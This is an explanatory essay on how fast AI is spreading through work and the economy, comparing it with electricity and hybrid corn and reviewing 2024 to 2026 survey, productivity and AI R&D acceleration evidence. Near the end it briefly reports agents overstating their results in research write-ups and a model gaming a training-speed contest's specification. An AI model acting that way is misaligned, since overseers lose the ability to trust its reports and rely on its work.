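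The later 1990s seemed to support David. Between 1995 and 1998, output per hour in American private business grew about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5% over the previous five years. But Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, says the boom faded disappointingly early, after perhaps ten years. A delay can explain why the payoff from computers came late but not why it ended so soon, so the paradox is only partly resolved.

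Krugman also thinks people rely too heavily on electrification when they look for precedents for AI. He thinks the great productivity boom after the Second World War deserves equal weight, and that no radical new technology drove it. Output per hour grew faster then than in the late 1990s. If productivity can grow quickly without a major new technology and slowly despite one, the date of an invention is a poor guide to when growth will speed up. David (1989) also acknowledged that the analogy between computers and electricity would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

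### The productivity J-curve

A company that installs new software often has to retrain its staff and redesign their work. This is an investment, but official statistics measure it poorly because it produces nothing as visible as a machine. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) showed that measured productivity growth can therefore be too low while companies are making these investments and too high later, when they benefit from them. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in a J shape.

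Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the company's work instead of producing units. Output falls to 90 units a year, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. In the third year, all 100 return to production and make 106 units with the new methods, so productivity appears to jump by 18% (106/90 ≈ 1.18).

If the statistics had counted the redesign as investment worth ten units a year, total output would have been 100 in each of the first two years and 106 in the third. The six extra units would be the return on an investment of 20, like the return on a machine. The fall and most of the jump appear only because the statistics leave out the investment.

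Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method to American data on computer hardware and software. They estimated that total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of all inputs, was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The gap had been 11.3% at the end of 2004, so official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. That is meaningful but small compared with the slowdown that prompted the Solow paradox, when total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2% to 0.3% a year.

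In 2018 they found that investment related to AI was also distorting the figures, although the effect was still small. This explanation is hard to test for AI while the investment is under way, because the J-curve predicts weak productivity growth in the early years, and growth would also be weak if AI were not very useful. Better data on what companies spend to reorganise their work would help to distinguish the two. If companies spend little and productivity stays flat, the J-curve cannot be the reason.

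### Fast technologies and failed ones

The best-known histories may make slow adoption look more typical than it is. Hybrid corn replaced older varieties in Iowa within a decade, and 4G networks reached most of the countries studied within a few years. American households have tended to adopt newer technologies faster than older ones, and ChatGPT continued that trend.

In the fast cases, users could keep most of what they already had. An Iowa farmer could plant hybrid seed in the same field with the same equipment, and phone companies could add 4G to networks that already had masts and customers. By contrast, a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors needed a different building.

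Research on past technologies also leaves out most of the failures. *Time for a Change* notes that people ignore the vast majority of inventions, and that even major innovations typically took 15 to 40 years from invention to first practical use. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a database of 104, partly because the data on them covered both rich and poor countries. A technology that never spread widely would probably not have such data. Average lags therefore apply to technologies that succeeded and don't measure how likely a new technology is to succeed.

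The estimated lags for recent technologies are probably too short as well. Researchers can estimate a lag only after a country has adopted the technology. For example, if a country adopts the internet 80 years after its invention in 1983, that lag can't appear in any data until 2063. Lags have fallen, but the table above probably overstates the decline. The telephone and electricity took decades to reach many of the countries that adopted them.

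### Comparing AI forecasts with the past

These histories can help readers judge whether a forecast assumes unusually fast or slow adoption, but they can't show when the AI transition will happen. Even among successful technologies, the middle 80% of lags in Comin and Mestieri's data ran from 8 to 82 years, and almost any forecast for AI would fit within that range.

The table below compares the technologies by the growth rate that would connect two figures for each, using the logistic formula and assuming a ceiling of 100%. The AI rows use forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel and from the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues.

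| Case | Change in use | Growth rate (r) | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 0.7% of acreage in 1933 to 99.5% in 1943 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Hybrid corn in the United States | 0.1% of acreage in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960 | 0.38 | 12 |
| Electric motors in American factories | 5% of drive capacity in 1899 to 78% in 1929 | 0.14 | 31 |
| AI at work, LEAP experts | 4% of work hours in late 2024 to 18% in 2030 | 0.30 | 15 |
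| AI at work, American public | 4% of work hours in late 2024 to 10% in 2030 | 0.18 | 25 |
| AI at work, economists | 10% of work hours in 2030 to 40% in 2050 | 0.09 | 49 |

LEAP's experts expect AI to spread about twice as fast as electric motors did, but more slowly than hybrid corn did across the United States. That would be fast for a technology that requires companies to reorganise, though not unprecedented. The public's forecast is much closer to the pace of electric motors.

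The economists' forecast is the most surprising. It implies that after 2030 AI will spread more slowly than motors did, unless AI never assists with more than half of all work hours. If the ceiling is exactly half, the implied growth rate is 0.14, the same as for motors. Predicting that adoption will be slower than experts expect is therefore a much stronger claim when the experts are economists. For it to hold after 2030, AI would have to spread more slowly than motors, a standard example of a slow technology, or stop spreading at a fairly low level.

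The comparison is rough because each rate depends on only two figures, and an hour of work that includes one chatbot question is not equivalent to an acre planted entirely with hybrid corn. It also covers only use, not economic effects. If AI follows the pattern of electricity, economic growth could remain ordinary for years after AI assists with a large share of work, then rise quickly once companies have reorganised.

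The past is least informative about AI that is much more capable than today's, because such AI might do work that people had to do for earlier technologies. Much of the delay with electric motors and hybrid corn was the time people took to design factories that made the best use of the motors and to breed a corn variety for Alabama.

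## How far AI has spread since 2022 and what it has changed

Generative AI gained users faster than almost any earlier technology, but most of them still use it for only a small part of their work. The most detailed comparison with the past, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, calculates how long electricity, telephones, microwave ovens and other technologies each took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of American households. It then fits a trend line to the times for each level. The fitted time to reach 70% fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 years in 2000.

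The predictions below come from extending the lines to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figures cover Americans who used it at least once a week.

| Level of adoption | Time the trend predicts | Time ChatGPT took |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 years | Just under 2 years |
| 30% | 10.5 years | About 2.5 years |
| 50% | 12 years | – |
| 70% | 13 years | – |

ChatGPT therefore reached both levels about four times as fast as the trend. The 10% result is more surprising because newer technologies had not clearly reached their first 10% of households sooner than older ones. They had mainly spread faster from there to the majority.

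The comparison has several weak points. One is that Epoch AI compares individuals with households, which probably makes ChatGPT's adoption look slower than it was, because a household counts as soon as one member has the technology. If 10% of people use ChatGPT and everyone lives in two-person households, up to 20% of households have a user.

Price is a more serious problem for comparing ChatGPT with older technologies. A family that wanted a refrigerator had to buy one, whereas anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT for free. In April 2025 only about 5% of its users paid for a subscription. ChatGPT spread quickly in large part because people had already spent decades buying computers and connecting them to the internet. Using a chatbot once a week is also a much smaller commitment than wiring a house for electricity.

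The result also depends on the starting date. OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, about two years before ChatGPT, and counting from that release, the time to reach 10% would be about four years. It would be about seven years counting from 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That is close to the eight years that the trend predicts. ChatGPT's release is probably the fairest starting point, since few people could have used the earlier systems.

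Epoch AI also had to estimate the number of American users from the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website. It left out technologies that had not reached 70% of households by 2005, including the internet, but found that this made little difference. These problems don't overturn the conclusion that people started using AI unusually quickly, but they make the comparison weak evidence about how quickly AI will change organisations.

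### How deeply people and firms use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track generative AI with a quarterly survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* report recent results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monitor *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, includes data on how often people use generative AI.

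The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results up to November 1, 2026, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts them by firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports what firms do with AI, based on a longer set of Census questions that firms answered between November 2025 and January 2026.

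| Measure of use in the United States | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Adults who use it every week | About 55% | May 2026 | Calculated from Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Adults who use it every day | About 15% | May 2026 | Calculated from Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | May 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
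| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Work hours in which it assists | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | Late October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| Firms with 250 or more employees that did | 41% | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 | Willison |
| Firms that use AI in more than three business functions | About 8% | Winter 2025–26 | Calculated from Bonney and colleagues |

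About 60% of adults use generative AI, up from 45% in August 2024, but it assists with only about 6% of work hours, up from 4.1%. All the measures that researchers have repeated are rising. Use outside work grew from 45.9% of adults in the second quarter of 2025 to 54.8% a year later (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*).

#### Functions within firms

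Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as finance or customer service. Weighting firms by their number of employees raised the figure to 32%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions in the survey, most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and information technology (41%).

Workers sometimes adopt AI before their employer does. In 23% of firms, at least some workers used AI for their own tasks, mainly to write, analyse documents and look for information. Some firms also adopt AI in a business function while their workers do not use it for their tasks.

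The firms expected the adoption rate to reach 22% within six months, and by late July 2026 it was 21.8%. Adoption varied widely by industry in the spring. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate at about 40% in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail.

#### Occupations and tasks

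The St. Louis Fed article calls adoption "widespread but shallow". Nearly 14,000 workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had AI helping most of the people who did them.

In occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job. For example, 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI, but no task in the survey has an adoption rate above 70%. Animal caretakers (5%) and licensed practical nurses (10%) use it least.

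AI's abilities only partly explain who uses it. Researchers often rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, and one such ranking predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI. Only 17% do, probably because they handle private records and their mistakes can have serious consequences. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use AI, about twice the predicted share. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more tasks than newer users do, which suggests that people will use AI more widely in their work as they gain experience, even if the AI does not improve.

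There is some evidence that managers' decisions, as well as the technology, limit how fast AI spreads. The working paper *Mind the Gap*, as summarised by Nielsen in *AI Use in the Real World*, found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with 32% in six large European economies. Among workers without formal AI training, 47% of those whose employers encouraged them to use it did so, compared with 10% of the others. After accounting for encouragement, the difference between America and Europe almost disappeared. But employers may encourage AI mainly where it is already useful, so encouragement may explain less than these figures suggest.

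### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of American AI adoption for late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts. About 18% of firms used AI, while 41% of workers used generative AI for work. About 54% of the labour force worked at firms that used large language models, and 78% worked at firms that used any kind of AI.

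These figures can all be right because large firms use AI more and employ most people. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. For example, an economy might have nine firms of 10 people each and one firm of 910. If only the large firm has adopted AI, and a third of its staff use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers work for a firm that does.

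The wording of survey questions matters nearly as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that some businesses used AI for hiring or accounting but answered no because they did not think this counted. When the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", the measured rate nearly doubled to about 18%, and in manufacturing it rose by 159%. The new wording caused the whole increase, so a chart that joins the old and new figures shows a false surge in adoption.

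The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The rate was 24.6% just before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys. The new name seems to have made little difference, though two surveys are limited evidence.

Some high figures come from unusual samples. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses this count to put adoption at more than half of businesses in September 2026. Epoch AI suspects that Ramp's customers adopt technology earlier than other firms, but Ramp's index also leaves out free tools and AI features in other software. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports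 a survey of small business owners who had all taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. Owners who seek out such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most, yet only 15% of those surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

Surveys also differ in how often someone has to use AI to count as a user. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 52% of workers used AI in Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's total includes people who use AI only a few times a year, as Fortune (2026) explained when reporting an earlier round. Only 30% used it frequently, and 15% daily.

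The Federal Reserve's annual household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job in October 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). A month later, Bick and colleagues' survey found 41%. This gap is harder to explain because both surveys asked individuals about generative AI at work. The true level could be well below the figures people usually quote, so tracking one survey with the same wording over time is more informative than comparing levels across surveys.

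### The apparent stall of late 2025

In late 2025, several sources suggested that businesses were losing interest in AI. Mint estimated from Census data that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest firms. In a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues, the share of workers using generative AI fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that the share of the company's customers paying for AI did not grow in November, when it was 45%.

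Mint suggested several reasons. Firms might have been putting off investment because of trade wars and uncertain interest rates. Middle managers might have started AI projects to please their superiors and then quietly dropped them. Or companies might have been disappointed with the results. In one poll of executives, 45% said the returns from AI had fallen short of their expectations and 10% said they had exceeded them.

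But the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming shows no stall. The figures below, from their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, give the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs.

| Quarter | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 33.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 31.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 32.7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 35.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 37.4% |
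| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 40.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 43.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% |

Use rose fastest in the last quarter of 2025, while commentators were discussing the stall. Mint had cited the same research team's figures for daily use at work, which barely changed between August 2024 (12.1%) and August 2025 (12.6%). But the August 2024 results seem unusually high, since overall use at work was lower in the next two quarters. Allen found that daily use grew by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025.

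Growth then resumed in the other sources. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) reported a record 50.4% for March 2026, and Ramp's figure reached 56% in July. The Census Bureau's rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, with the same wording throughout. The exception is Hartley's survey, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab still lists as showing a decline. The stall therefore lasted a few months at most, and was partly due to noisy surveys. Household computer adoption paused in a similar way in the late 1980s, then grew quickly in the 1990s.

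### Revenue and intensity of use

A firm that buys one chatbot subscription and a firm that runs thousands of agents both count as adopters, but revenue helps to distinguish them. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI more than tripled from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 to at least $100 billion in July 2026.

Over roughly the same period, the share of American work hours in which workers used AI rose only from 5.7% to 6.3%. The revenue is global and the hours are American, but that can't explain such a large gap. Existing customers must be spending far more per hour of use, as programmers do when they leave several agents running at once.

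Spending is also uneven. TechInformed reports that the median firm among the 1% of Ramp's customers that spend most on AI spent $7,401 a month per employee, compared with $12 for the median customer that paid for AI. Rapid revenue growth is therefore good evidence that some firms have come to depend on AI, but weak evidence about the typical firm.

Because prices are falling, AI companies' revenue could stop growing even while their customers use more AI. These companies charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimates that the average price of a million tokens fell by 41% from its March 2026 peak, from $1.15 to $0.68. At the lower price, a customer with a fixed budget could use 69% more tokens. Some businesses have also made cheaper models the default for their staff.

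### Productivity in individual tasks

Experiments show that AI can make people much more productive at some tasks. The table gives examples from *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of research up to March 2026.

| Work | Participants | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support at a software company | 5,172 agents | 14–15% more problems solved an hour |
| Programming at three companies | Nearly 5,000 developers | 26% more completed code changes |
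| Breast cancer screening in Sweden | 105,934 women | 44% fewer scan readings and 29% more cancers detected |
| Management consulting | 758 consultants | 25% faster on tasks that suited AI, but 19 percentage points worse on a task that did not |
| Running a small business in Kenya | 640 entrepreneurs | No significant average effect on revenue or profit |
| Programming in familiar open-source projects | 16 developers | 19% slower |

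The Swedish trial is especially relevant to the argument that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Doctors normally read each scan twice, and AI removed much of that work while finding more cancers. But the radiologists were experienced and worked in one country, and other health systems may want their own trials before changing how they screen.

Less experienced workers often gained the most from AI. In customer support, they solved 30–35% more problems an hour, while the most skilled agents gained little. In the Kenyan study, by contrast, entrepreneurs who were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were struggling did 8–10% worse. An entrepreneur has to judge whether the advice is good, whereas a support agent can use a suggested reply directly.

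METR's experiment with open-source developers is small, and its participants used the AI tools of 2025, which were much weaker than today's agents. Its most useful finding is that the developers misjudged how AI affected their own speed. They expected AI to make them 24% faster. They were 19% slower with it, but afterward still believed it had made them 20% faster. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them could be badly wrong for the same reason.

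AI can also reduce how much workers learn, which a company would not notice if it measured only their finished work. In another experiment, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only slightly sooner and scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

#### From tasks to firms

The gains look much smaller across whole firms. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of firms used AI. But according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese article on the survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29%. The executives expected a 1.4% gain over the next three years.

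Imas cites a study of over 12,000 European firms, which estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. The 0.29% average includes firms that did not use AI, but even if all of the gain came from users, it would be only about 0.4% for each (0.29/0.69), or about a tenth of the European estimate. Executives may not notice gains spread thinly across many employees, while the European researchers may not have fully adjusted for advantages that adopters already had. The European study found larger gains at firms that spent more on training, which fits the argument that reorganisation matters.

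Few workers say AI has transformed work either. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026. Even in organisations that had adopted AI, only about one in ten employees strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

### National productivity

American workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6% in late 2024. If they turned all the saved time into extra output, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. Only the increase since late 2024 adds to growth over that period, and 0.6 percentage points over seven quarters is about 0.3 points a year. That would be the most AI could have added if the workers' estimates were right and covered all of its effects, but they leave out better-quality work and anything agents do unattended. The true figure could therefore be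 higher, though it could also be lower because some people spend the saved time on longer breaks.

An effect of 0.3 points is hard to find in national figures, which vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons. Imas reports that the economist Jason Furman found that output per hour grew by 2.8% in 2025 and by an average of 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025. Furman had doubted that AI was affecting the national figures, but changed his mind after the government revised them upwards. Erik Brynjolfsson had already argued that the gains were visible.

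Later data weaken their case. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI use had grown strongly over that year, so productivity growth should have sped up if AI were already its main driver. One year is too short to rule out a contribution, and under the J-curve, firms' spending on reorganisation can hide early gains. But 2.1% is also slightly below the average since 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT.

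AI probably explains only part of the link between adoption and productivity growth in *Mind the Gap*. Nielsen reports that industries with 10 percentage points more AI adoption had 2 to 5 points more total productivity growth over the last few years. If AI caused all of this, adoption by 43% of American workers would have raised productivity by roughly 9 to 21%. That is more than the total growth over three years, which was less than 8% at 2.5% a year. It is more likely that industries such as software, whose productivity was already growing quickly, also adopted AI first.

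#### Data centres

Building data centres can raise economic growth before anyone uses the AI inside them. National accounts count a new data centre as investment, like a new factory. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported chips. The imports cancel out of gross domestic product (GDP), which measures production within the country, and the remaining $4 billion counts as output that year, even if the data centre is never used.

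Mint expects big technology companies to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030, and cites JPMorgan Chase's estimate that they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify that spending. The $100 billion in revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 is about 15% of the required $650 billion.

High investment shows that companies expect people to use much more AI, but it is only indirect evidence of how much they use today. A fall in construction would slow economic growth even if workers kept using AI more. Researchers testing how fast AI spreads should therefore look at work hours, tasks and productivity in the firms that use it, rather than construction.

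### Young workers' jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already replacing workers concerns young programmers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% from 2024. According to Nielsen, the number of older developers kept growing, which makes an industry-wide slump a less convincing explanation. We would expect this pattern if experienced developers were giving AI the simple work that companies used to hire beginners for.

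The main contrary evidence comes from *Mind the Gap*, which compared industries in the United States and 29 European countries and found no clear association between AI adoption and changes in employment. Surveys of firms gave similar results. Over 90% of the executives in the four-country survey saw no effect on jobs, and Bonney and colleagues found that only 2% of American firms using AI had reduced employment because of it.

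Both findings can be correct. If developers under 26 make up 5% of an industry's staff, a 20% fall in their number reduces total employment there by only 1%, which a comparison of whole industries could easily miss. An executive who stopped hiring graduates but laid nobody off might also say that AI had not affected employment.

Neither side has established what caused the fall in employment among young developers. When companies become cautious for any reason, they often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners most. A better test would compare young developers at firms that adopted AI heavily with those at similar firms that did not. Bonney and colleagues come closest to this. They found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations tended to have falling employment. They found no such association with individual workers' use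 of AI once they accounted for these changes. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that job losses may depend on firms reorganising and could grow as more firms do so.

Executives in the four-country survey predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Stanford HAI reports that a third of organisations expect AI to reduce their workforce within a year.

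### Current use and the forecasts for 2030

Generative AI assisted with 6.3% of American work hours in spring 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. The median LEAP expert expected the share to be 18% in 2030, while the public and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected about 10%. Whether the share is on course for 10% or 18% depends on how one extends the trend since late 2024.

| Assumption about growth after spring 2026 | Share of work hours in mid-2030 |
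|---|---|
| The same number of percentage points each year | 11–12% |
| An S-curve with the same growth rate and a ceiling of 100% | 16–18% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about whether the 4.1% figure dates from the third or fourth quarter of 2024. Under either growth assumption, adoption is ahead of what the public and the economists expected, and in 2028 or early 2029 it would pass the levels they forecast for 2030. It is either well behind the LEAP experts' forecast or roughly in line with it, depending on the assumption. The S-curve is the more plausible assumption, though these early figures can't confirm it.

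LEAP's panelists underestimated AI use at the end of 2025, so they evidently expected growth to come later. AI use could still fall short of 18%.

Executives' expectations give some reason to expect a slowdown. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in a survey of firms in seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4% of firms, on balance, expected to start using AI over the next three years. Firms in most of the countries expected to use generative AI less. But these answers concern whether a firm uses AI at all, and most of the growth in hours of AI use could come from firms that already use it.

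The measure may also become less useful. If an agent works overnight without supervision, its work adds no AI-assisted human hours. If a company replaces an employee with AI, that person's hours disappear from the total. Rapid adoption of highly capable AI could therefore leave the share of assisted hours below 18%, making the experts look too optimistic even though they had underestimated how fast AI would spread.

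AI's effect on employment has been much smaller than in the boldest predictions, such as Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10–20% by 2030. Stanford HAI's 2026 report found no large-scale job losses in overall employment data.

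## Whether advanced AI would escape the delays of earlier technologies

Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to improve them, buy them and then rearrange their work around them. AGI might avoid some of these delays. AI could do the research that improves it, so its development would not have to wait for customers. And if AGI could take over whole jobs as they stand, employers would have less to rearrange.

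### Whether AI can speed up its own development

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models.

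METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the doubling could be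 real. A year's worth of earlier progress takes six months at twice the old pace, but almost nine at 1.4 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. New methods can certainly speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's "thinking" models. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, well before the acceleration that METR measured, so reasoning models probably explain only part of it. A more recent invention that Anthropic has kept secret could explain more.

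Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from ruling that out. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving competitors a roadmap. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean critics can examine the estimate of the pace far better than the estimate of AI's share.

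#### Anthropic's own estimates

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in a private version. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

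Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters there even though it is trivial as a measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

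Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that figure.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why gains in productivity should be much larger than gains in progress, so a twelvefold gain in productivity can be consistent with a twofold gain in progress.

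1. **Progress also comes from larger training runs.** Suppose training compute and better software each contributed half of past progress, and only software sped up. Software would then have to improve three times as fast to double the total (1 + 3 = 4, twice the original 1 + 1). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. **Better software also requires computing power for experiments.** If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving software two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
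3. **Good ideas become harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it takes still more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times.

Ten is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and treating labour and computing power as equally important is a simplification. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, as METR's experiment with open-source developers found.

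A survey at OpenAI suggests a far smaller effect. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If agents multiply each person's output, a team that would give up at most 40% of its people to keep them must be getting about 1.7 times as much from each person (1/0.6). The true figure could be higher, since people don't like to give up colleagues and new hires can't quickly replace the knowledge of those who leave. Anthropic's internal models may also be better than OpenAI's. But these effects would have to be large to explain the gap between 1.7 and 12.

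#### Tests in which AI works alone

AI has done much worse when researchers asked it to make discoveries by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the paper on the human method, which has an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

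Kirgis and colleagues ran a broader test in July, which MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, a computer, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for a conference and scored it 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they misjudged what was worth publishing, stuck with approaches that weren't working, and responded unimaginatively to flaws they found in the research design. A different model working with different software failed in the same ways.

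AI does better when the goal is to improve a number. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes an AI system that optimized a piece of code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, until it ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The expert engineers who set the task said the AI's strategy resembled that of the best humans, "but executed better". By contrast, original human research produced Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, which cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%. Although the percentages are similar, Muon is a general method that other researchers can build on, while the AI's improvement refines one piece of code.

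Even on well-defined tasks, someone has to check how the AI reached its goal. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 excelled at the task, but it was also very good at following the instructions literally while defeating their purpose.

#### How the results fit together

Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested AI working without people, whereas METR studied Anthropic, where people use AI, and found that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting them. For example, a researcher might have ten ideas, one of them good, and need a week to test each. If agents write the code and watch the training runs so that each test takes a day, the researcher finds the good idea in at most ten days instead of ten weeks, even though the agents contributed no ideas of their own.

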